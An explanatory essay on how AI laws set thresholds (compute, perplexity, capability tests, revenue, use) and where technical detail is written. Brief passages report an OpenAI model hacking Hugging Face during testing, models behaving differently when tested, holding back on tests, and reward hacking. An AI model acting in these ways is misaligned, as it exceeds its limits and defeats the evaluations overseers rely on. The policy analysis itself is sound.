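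California's SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute. Anthropic had supported SB 53 but called that threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

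A lower threshold would cover the 200-billion-parameter model in the example above, but it would help only for a while, because more compute multipliers would bring later models under it too. The disclosure also worries people who want international agreements based on monitoring large data centers. backslashN argues that if 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, unmonitored computing power may soon be enough for a dangerous one. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and he guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26 FLOP.

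Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when it answers. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, and more steps often produce a better answer. At two operations per parameter per token, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens, roughly one 45-millionth of the compute used to pretrain it. A user can therefore get a good deal of extra ability by adding computation that is tiny compared with the training total, and none of it counts toward the thresholds.

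For some harms, the size of a model hardly matters. A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people with a tiny fraction of the compute a chatbot needs. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. A lower threshold of this kind helps only in fields that lawmakers have already identified as sensitive.

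### Measuring abilities, company size or uses

A rule could target dangerous abilities directly, covering any model that has them. Several developers already do this in their own safety policies. They name certain abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic training make a biological weapon, and treat the risk as intolerable unless they have enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes measuring such an ability by having novices attempt a simulated version of the key steps, with and without the model, to see how much it raises their success rate.

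A test like this measures danger much more directly than a count of operations does. It is also slow and expensive, and it can start only once there is a model to test. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that rules based on abilities depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to support such rules. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs to speed up AI research were also getting harder to measure.

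A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, was a standard benchmark for years. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A law with a threshold of 85% would have singled out GPT-4 in 2023, but it would soon have been useless for distinguishing between leading models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is meant to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models from different years.

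A legal threshold would also give developers a reason to want low scores. A company could give its model little time or few tools during the test. The model itself might also distort the score, since newer models are better at spotting the artificial features of a test, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains. OpenAI studied this with tests of behavior and found that the scores were still useful for comparing models, but models behaved somewhat differently in real use.

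Company size is much easier to establish. SB 53 reserves many of its duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Lieu and Moran chose the same figure. Accountants already check revenue, and a company that earns this much can afford a compliance department. But revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded start-up can build a frontier model before it has any revenue, while a company with high revenue may train only modest models.

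A law can also attach duties to how people use a system. Colorado's 2024 law did this for consequential decisions such as hiring, and the AI Act does it for a list of high-risk uses, alongside its compute threshold. Such a law covers the small program that ranks applicants, and lawmakers don't have to know how anyone trained it. But OpenAI's model was still being tested when it broke into Hugging Face, so it had no customers or official use for such a law to regulate.

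### Scoring a model by how well it predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed building limits around perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score it, researchers take text that was not in its training data and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then they calculate:

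L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token)

perplexity = exp(L)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and the sum runs over all of them. Researchers call L the log-perplexity or the loss. They call it the "pretraining loss" when they measure it on a model that has only been through pretraining. Lower is better for both L and perplexity.

For example, a model might give the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −2.30, which add up to about −4.61. Dividing by four and dropping the minus sign gives an L of 1.15 and a perplexity of 3.16. On average, the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a guess among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, for an L of 0.68 and a perplexity of 1.98.

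The figures Pachocki published in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* are values of L. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. By November 2026 OpenAI had reached losses below 0.8, a range Pachocki links to the recent leaps in cybersecurity and mathematics. Groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76. Between GPT-3.5 and that model, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which looks like a tiny change.

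Pachocki argues that pretraining gives a model abilities that nobody designed and that are hard to predict, and that later techniques mostly draw them out. Benchmarks can test only for abilities someone has thought of, and they become less useful over time, whereas researchers have tracked perplexity since before GPT-3. He expects more transformative abilities when L reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 and says he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce many improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, too quickly for work on monitoring to keep up.

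He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements," and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. For example, a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning would be a sufficient advance. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date, so there is no rule yet for developers to follow.

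Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a quarter of the compute, that could bring it under a compute limit, but its perplexity stays the same, so a perplexity limit still applies. An employee of the evaluation group METR who posts as Tenobrus made a similar point in a personal comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Developers can also forecast the loss before training and watch it fall during the run, so they could stop before crossing a limit.

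### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki admits that developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI measured its own models on a fixed snapshot of its code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would look worse on such a test than they really were, because of their training data.

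The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its score, because L is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a 400-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. The first splits the passage into 100 tokens, so its L is 0.8. The second splits it into 80 longer tokens, so its L is 1.0. If a limit forbade any L below 0.9, only the first model would break it. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte if each character takes up one byte.

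Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that companies may need to switch to bits per byte. Microsoft has already compared its MAI-2 Base model directly with the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokens. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the other model's score. So companies can solve the problem if they cooperate, although a regulator would have to make sure that the test text stayed secret and that every company used it.

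Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low L can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. If the minimum were 0.3, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.6, the same step would remove 37.5%. Pachocki expects small reductions in L to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so if limits on L were evenly spaced, each step might allow a bigger leap than the last.

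He also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses improvements made outside pretraining. For example, a model that reasons step by step before answering can do far more than the same model without doing so, but its perplexity is no better. Anthropic's reply concentrated on these missed improvements.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. To show what it misses, he put OpenAI's losses next to scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

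| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out much greater ability.

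These numbers are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki wrote of perplexity "and other measurements," which he did not specify. A defender of his plan could also argue that GPT-4.5 was the right model to stop first. If pretraining creates the potential and later training draws it out, GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3, and OpenAI could have added reasoning training later. The capability score also depends on which benchmarks it uses, and these may favor the mathematics and coding that reinforcement learning improves most.

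Mowshowitz's reading of the OpenAI curve supports both sides in part. He finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit would have captured hardly any of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5. From GPT-5.3 on, pretraining improved quickly again. He also doubts that lower perplexity caused the leap in mathematics, because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

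Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply from 凤凰网, explains that they could adjust their training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Using longer tokens would be one way. If the test were made of code, a developer might also leave most code out of pretraining and teach it afterward. The usual precautions against cheating, such as keeping the test secret, would not be enough, because they are meant for benchmarks on which companies want to look better than they are.

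A limit on pretraining would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. A model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them in ways its developer never intended, as the boat in OpenAI's racing game did. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Under the limit, models might therefore be harder to trust by the end of training, even if they were less capable after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's worries, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train and then advance faster once the limit was lifted.

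Kaplan wants companies to share their models' losses but would add a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the numbers. The additions would cover more of the danger, but each one reintroduces the problems of capability testing, and Kaplan's evidence depends on an index that Anthropic runs.

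### What each measure rewards

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a standard for measures meant to slow AI down. Restricting what is measured should substantially slow progress, even when companies relabel their work to escape the rule, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the measure. Experts can mostly agree on how to measure training compute, but restricting it slows progress less as training becomes more efficient. Perplexity closely tracks progress in pretraining until a company has a reason to make its score worse.

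They suggest measuring the computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable, whichever model it is for. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the California government has recommended a narrower measure, a power to cap the compute that a company can devote to having AIs do AI research. Under such a cap, a company could own an extremely powerful model and sell access to it, as long as it limited how much the model worked on its successors.

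Every measure makes some ways of avoiding the rule cheaper than others:

| Measure | Likely to cover | Likely to miss | An easy way to stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models trained by brute force | Efficiently trained models; small models in sensitive uses | Train more efficiently, or spend more computing on each answer |
| Perplexity | Strong base models, such as GPT-4.5 | Weaker base models with heavy reinforcement learning, such as o3 | Use longer tokens, or move training to later stages |
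| Capability tests | Models that score high, however their developers made them | Abilities nobody tests for; models that hold back | Test with few tools and little time |
| Company revenue | Models from big companies | A start-up's first frontier model | Put the developer in a separate company |
| Use | Systems of any size in listed fields | Unreleased models; new uses | Describe the product as something else |

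Some of this avoidance is good for the public. A company that trains more efficiently to stay under a compute threshold also saves electricity, and one that keeps its software out of hiring decisions does what lawmakers intended. Making a model look worse at predicting text has no such benefit.

Whether combining measures helps depends on how lawmakers combine them. Many of SB 53's duties apply only when a developer has both a model above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue, so a developer that misses either condition avoids those duties. The AI Act comes closer to requiring just one condition, because the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on grounds that include its number of users. Requiring both conditions makes sense if lawmakers worry more about burdening small companies than about missing a dangerous model. Otherwise, requiring only one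 makes more sense.

The right measure also depends on what the rule requires for the models it covers. If the developer only has to publish a safety plan and report incidents, covering a harmless model by mistake just creates some unnecessary paperwork. A crude measure that is available early, such as training compute, is then good enough, provided the threshold is low enough to allow for efficiency gains. Under a limit like Pachocki's, the same mistake could halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the rule could also miss a model that people needed to stop. Such a rule needs to be based on evidence about what the finished model can do, even though that evidence arrives later and experts will argue about it.

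## Where should the technical detail be written, and who may change it?

Lawmakers who have chosen a measure still have to decide where to write it down and who may change it. A compute threshold, for example, may need updating when developers find a way to train the same model with less compute. The EU put its threshold in the AI Act but lets the European Commission amend the number on its own initiative, without a new law. California put its threshold in SB 53 and told a state department to recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

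Technical detail can go into five kinds of document: statutes, delegated rules (binding rules that agencies or ministers make), technical standards, codes of practice and company policies. A code of practice is a detailed document that companies can follow to show that they meet a more general legal duty. All five are exposed to capture, though at different points. Capture happens when companies gain control over the content of rules meant to restrain them.

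| Where the detail is | Who writes it | How fast it can change | Who can challenge it | Who can capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislators and their staff | Years | Voters; courts, mostly on constitutional grounds | Lobbyists who reach the drafters early |
| Delegated rule | An agency or minister | Months to years | Anyone who comments on a draft; those affected can often sue | Regulated companies; the government of the day |
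| Technical standard | A committee of a standards body | Usually years | Mainly other committee members | Companies that can pay staff to attend |
| Code of practice | Experts, officials or an industry group | Months | Participants during drafting; the regulator that has to accept it | Companies whose signatures the regulator wants |
| Company policy | The company | Days | Nobody, unless a law gives a regulator or court a say | The company already controls it |

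Slow change has advantages. If an agency can tighten a threshold in a month, the next administration can abolish it just as quickly, and companies will have wasted the money they spent complying.

### When it pays to decide in advance

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers fix beforehand, from standards, whose content a judge or regulator supplies afterward. "Report an incident within 15 days" is a rule, and "report an incident promptly" is a standard. These legal standards are different from the technical standards that engineers write.

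Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyzed the choice as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out in advance what they should require. Legal standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess what a court would decide, and the court then has to work it out for the case in front of it. How often a law will apply therefore matters a great deal. If n is the number of times people will have to apply it, a rule is cheaper overall when

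n > (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) / (cost of applying the standard − cost of applying the rule)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed rule on incident reports costs $2 million in staff time and consultation to write, while a standard that only requires companies to report "promptly" costs $200,000. Each time a company has an incident, it spends $5,000 on legal advice under the rule and $50,000 under the standard. After 40 incidents, the savings on legal advice cover the extra cost of writing the rule. Detail therefore suits cases that are numerous and alike, such as labels on AI-generated images, which thousands of companies have to add and can add in much the same way.

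A protocol for testing whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack is a much worse candidate for a rule. Only a handful of developers would use it, each new model may need different tests, and the protocol might be outdated after a dozen uses. Only uses before the detail becomes outdated count toward n, so rapid technical change weakens the case for rules even when lawmakers get the details right at first.

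Kaplow also points out that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a legal standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. This matters a lot for harm that can't be undone. A standard also gives companies an incentive to act strategically, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on the cost of a precaution, which the company knows better than the regulator does.

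Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how complicated it is. "No release without an outside test" is a simple rule, while the Audio Home Recording Act was a very complicated one. A judge can likewise apply a legal standard by asking one question or weighing a dozen factors. So disliking long statutes isn't necessarily a reason to prefer vague ones.

### The case for general law

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges along the US east coast ran into a gale, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which could have picked up the storm warnings. No statute required one, and few tug owners supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and what counted as reasonable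 had changed with the technology, without an amendment to any statute.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) builds a general argument on this strength of the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. He writes that since the printing press, people have marveled at new technologies, then feared them, then legislated. The resulting statutes tend to be brittle. Lawmakers can't gather the scattered, changing knowledge they would need to write good detailed rules, and the companies with the most at stake organize best to influence the text. Procedure then makes the rules hard to update, which administrative law scholars call ossification. Fraud, negligence, contract and discrimination law already apply to everyone, whatever tools they use. Dickinson wants new law on technology to be "rare, modest, and general."

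One of his examples is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. Large platforms can afford to comply, so a law meant to restrain them may protect them from competition.

The main problem with relying on negligence is that courts usually act after the harm. In a later case Hand said a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a developer could spend $20 million to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million, so skipping the precaution is negligent. But a company worth only $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is $5 million. If it thought only about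 money, it would skip the precaution. In a real case nobody could give the judge an agreed value of P, which is why people want tests before release.

Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that opaque systems make harms hard to trace and that powerful developers can pass liability on to the often weaker organizations that use their products. It proposed a dedicated AI law as the remedy.

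Dickinson's point about capture is harder to answer, since the history of the EU's code partly supports it. But general wording doesn't remove the danger. Courts often judge what is reasonable by what an industry normally does, and when there are only a few frontier developers, those developers largely set the norm. *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a court can hold an entire industry to a higher standard, but that ruling came only after the barges had been lost.

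General law and detailed documents can also work together. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, predicted that American courts would treat a company's failure to follow the EU's code as evidence of negligence. This may be optimistic, since American judges don't have to measure care by a voluntary European document, but a published code would at least give a plaintiff's lawyer specific standards to cite.

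### From general duties to 40 measures

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), general-purpose AI entered the negotiations late, which left the provisions on it underspecified. Formal standards would have taken too long to fill the gaps before the duties took effect, so lawmakers added a code of practice.

The Act left much of the detail on copyright to the code. It requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the final code turns this duty into five measures. In one, signatories commit to using web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) report that copyright holders thought robots.txt gave them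 too few options, and that its designers never meant it for this purpose. A photographer, for instance, can't use it to protect a copy of her picture on somebody else's site. At least six alternatives existed, but copyright holders could not agree on one. The code also requires signatories to identify and obey other "appropriate" machine-readable signals, and the word "appropriate" is still vague.

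The European Commission says its AI Office began with a consultation that drew almost 430 submissions. Thirteen independent experts then led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs. Roughly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society, universities and governments joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs at each stage.

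| Version | What was new | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2024 | First text, arranged in goals, measures and sub-measures | 354 submissions |
| December 19, 2024 | Objectives, commitments and measures, with first examples of performance indicators | Until January 15 |
| March 11, 2025 | Two commitments for all developers and 16 more for those with systemic-risk models; a standard documentation form | Until March 30 |
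| July 10, 2025 | Final text of 40 measures in three chapters | No further round |

These details come mostly from the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Participants had 27 days over Christmas to comment on the second draft and 19 days to comment on the third. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some who praised the process as inclusive thought its speed and the technical knowledge it required made it hard to take part. A company with a compliance department can respond to a long technical draft in 19 days more easily than a children's charity.

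### A fight over an appendix

One dispute was over where the third draft put certain risks. It listed loss of control among the risks that developers had to assess, but moved threats to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration." CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from civil society groups and academics, pointed out that developers would choose which of these risks to look at, and that outside assessors would then examine only those.

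One argument for the change was legal. On one reading of the Act, a systemic risk has to come from a model's unusually strong capabilities, which would rule out discrimination because even a weak model can discriminate. Another argument was that the companies building products on a model were better placed to deal with such risks. The chairs also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many developers already had. The letter's signatories answered that the Act covers risks throughout a model's life, and that all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act.

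Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said the critics had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But he and four colleagues complained that last-minute changes had removed elements of public transparency and weakened risk assessment. They asked why nobody had consulted Parliament on these changes when most developers had reportedly received the full text.

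### Who had too much influence?

Industry and its critics each thought the other had too much influence over the Code. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* objected that model developers made up only about 4% of participants, although they knew the technology best and would have to follow the Code. CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, called the final version too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, used insider interviews and lobbying papers to argue that big technology companies had structural advantages from early on. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups also planned to complain to the EU's ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to help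 with the Code.

The 4% figure is a poor guide to influence. A thousand participants can each send in comments, but a developer that has its own workshop and sees the text early can negotiate. Nemitz and Oueslati, who call the process inclusive and want a strict code, point out that companies also had power because some officials measured the code's success by how many big companies signed. A company could therefore get weaker terms by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final.

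The Commission has some leverage of its own. A developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show that its own methods are good enough. Marcelin and Apraxine note that the Commission can also give the code general validity across the EU, unless a qualified majority of member states' representatives objects. Companies would gain much less by refusing to sign if they believed the Commission would do this.

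### The code in 2026

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2 and can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. The Commission says the most advanced developers must address risks that include threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

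The office had sent its first formal requests for information before the end of the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that some of the most advanced developers had received it. The office sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

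Even after four versions, companies and officials are still working out what the measures require. They do this in a Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the taskforce's meeting on July 17, 2026, the AI Office said data on how people use a model can form part of the monitoring required after release. The office also said that companies may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. These clauses judge a model by the danger it adds to what is already available. The restriction could matter more than many of the 40 measures, because without it a developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. The office published a report of the meeting on August 3, so outsiders can at least read what it decided.

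People outside the taskforce have other ways to take part. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent experts that supports the regulators. These help people report breaches but are less useful for challenging the measures themselves.

### Technical standards that came too late

A legislature that leaves technical detail to standards bodies may have to delay its law if the standards are late. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the AI Act relies on harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the standards were not ready, which *Regulating AI Agents* calls a key factor in the decision to postpone. The amendments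 known as the AI Omnibus moved most of these duties to December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

The EU could have enforced the general duties without the standards. Companies would then have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or data quality meant, and risk fines if they guessed wrong. Postponing the duties spares companies that risk but leaves job applicants without the protection for another 16 months.

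Standards committees are open in principle, but members need expertise and time, and companies can pay people to attend. Outsiders have often had to buy the finished documents. In a 2024 ruling on toy safety standards, the EU's highest court held that harmonized standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them.

Experts seem more willing to draw on industry's knowledge than to let industry regulate itself. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts about EU policy in several rounds. The panel gave standardization with industry a median rating of 4 as a way to keep AI regulation flexible. Its median agreement with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, was only 2.

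### Letting companies write their own rules

California's SB 53 leaves most of the detail to company policy. A large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights. The law doesn't set the risk level at which the developer must stop. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

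New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard a court would have to interpret. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after negotiating amendments that replaced most of the text with a design close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and created an oversight office in its financial regulator.

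This approach has advantages when nobody knows which safety methods work. Developers can try different methods and update them quickly, and the public can read the result. Because companies had published their frameworks, the signatories of the letter on the EU code could show that Meta's and Google's omitted bias and discrimination.

But a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. A framework that commits a developer to "consider" pausing is much safer to publish than one that commits it to pause when a model passes a particular test. Publication might embarrass a company into doing better, if journalists, customers or investors read the document and care. A minimum set by law would not depend on that. The EU's approach is between the two. Developers also write their own safety frameworks under the code, but the code specifies much more of what the frameworks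 must contain, and the AI Office can ask whether they are adequate.

### Colorado reopens its own law

Colorado's legislature agreed on a general duty in its 2024 law on high-risk AI and argued about the details later. It delayed the law's start to June 2026 because of disagreements about how to balance consumer protection with workability. Governor Jared Polis appointed a working group to find a compromise, and KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reports that the group agreed on one unanimously.

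The group's proposal combined a statute, rules written by the attorney general and existing law. The statute would require developers to tell their customers about a system's intended use, the categories of data behind it, its limits and how to monitor it. An employer or lender using the system would have to tell people, in plain language, what role AI played in a decision about them. The attorney general would write rules on what to disclose after a decision went against someone. Existing discrimination and consumer protection law would govern liability, with each company's responsibility depending on what it had done.

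The vote was unanimous, but Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original law, said the votes in favor came with "many caveats" and the proposal might need significant changes to pass. Robert Rodriguez, the law's main sponsor, wanted to be sure people could see a decision and correct errors. The phrase "reasonable care" had helped pass the law in 2024, but it had only postponed the argument about what companies would have to do, and Coloradans went without the law's protection in the meantime.

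### American agencies after Chevron

When Congress leaves detail out of a US federal statute, agencies have often filled it in. After *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 1984, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this *Chevron* doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for the federal observers on their boats. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's expertise persuasive, but they don't have to defer to its reading.

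Congress can still delegate to agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a statute may expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, or may use a flexible word such as "appropriate." The court then checks that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. Courts also continue to defer to agencies on many questions of fact.

So for AI laws, a great deal depends on whether legislators delegate decisions about technical detail to an agency. Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to revise its definitions of covered systems and companies, so a court would probably accept a new threshold if the department explained it well. But the bill doesn't define "shut down." If the department decided that the term included halting a training run and a developer sued, a judge would have to find the best reading of the words,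 unless another part of the bill clearly gave the department that choice.

Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example when the Court heard the case. She thought Congress could hardly see a week ahead on the subject and would want experts, not courts, to fill the gaps. Roberts answered that judges are the experts in reading statutes. The end of Chevron also makes it harder for each new administration to give the same words a new meaning, which helps companies and the public plan. But it makes vague drafting riskier, because the decision may go to a judge who has never had to think about what a training run is. State agencies are less affected, since state courts follow their own rules on deference.

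### A framework the public can't read

An agency that fears losing in court may avoid making rules. Dickinson warns that agencies burdened by procedure turn to guidance and informal pressure, which makes them less accountable. The US government's treatment of frontier models in 2026 looks like an example. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it said it did not require licensing. The export-control order that cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models came the same month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

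In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published list of questions about biological weapons would help developers train for the test and might help someone build a weapon. These reasons don't apply to which companies are covered, what result leads to a delay, or how a company can appeal. Without seeing those terms, a rival developer can't tell whether the government treats everyone alike, and the public can't tell whether the testing is strict.

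Such a framework can change faster than any law, which helps when a new model turns out to be dangerous, but it can also change for reasons unrelated to danger, and nobody outside would know.

### What should legislators keep for themselves?

The UK has considered this question before passing a general AI law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommended that Parliament keep thresholds, evaluation metrics, model access and reporting formats mostly out of primary legislation and delegate them to authorities with enough money and expertise. It also recommended that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body (then called the AI Safety Institute), develop the science but not become a regulator, because developers might then trust it less.

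Delegating technical detail weakens democratic control in Britain. Ministers usually make delegated rules through statutory instruments, which Parliament very rarely rejects and in most cases can't amend. Delegation still makes sense for numbers and test methods that will soon be outdated. The case is weaker for value judgments, such as which harms matter or how much risk is acceptable, because these don't become outdated. A statute can settle those judgments and require the agency to publish its reasons and review its numbers on a schedule.

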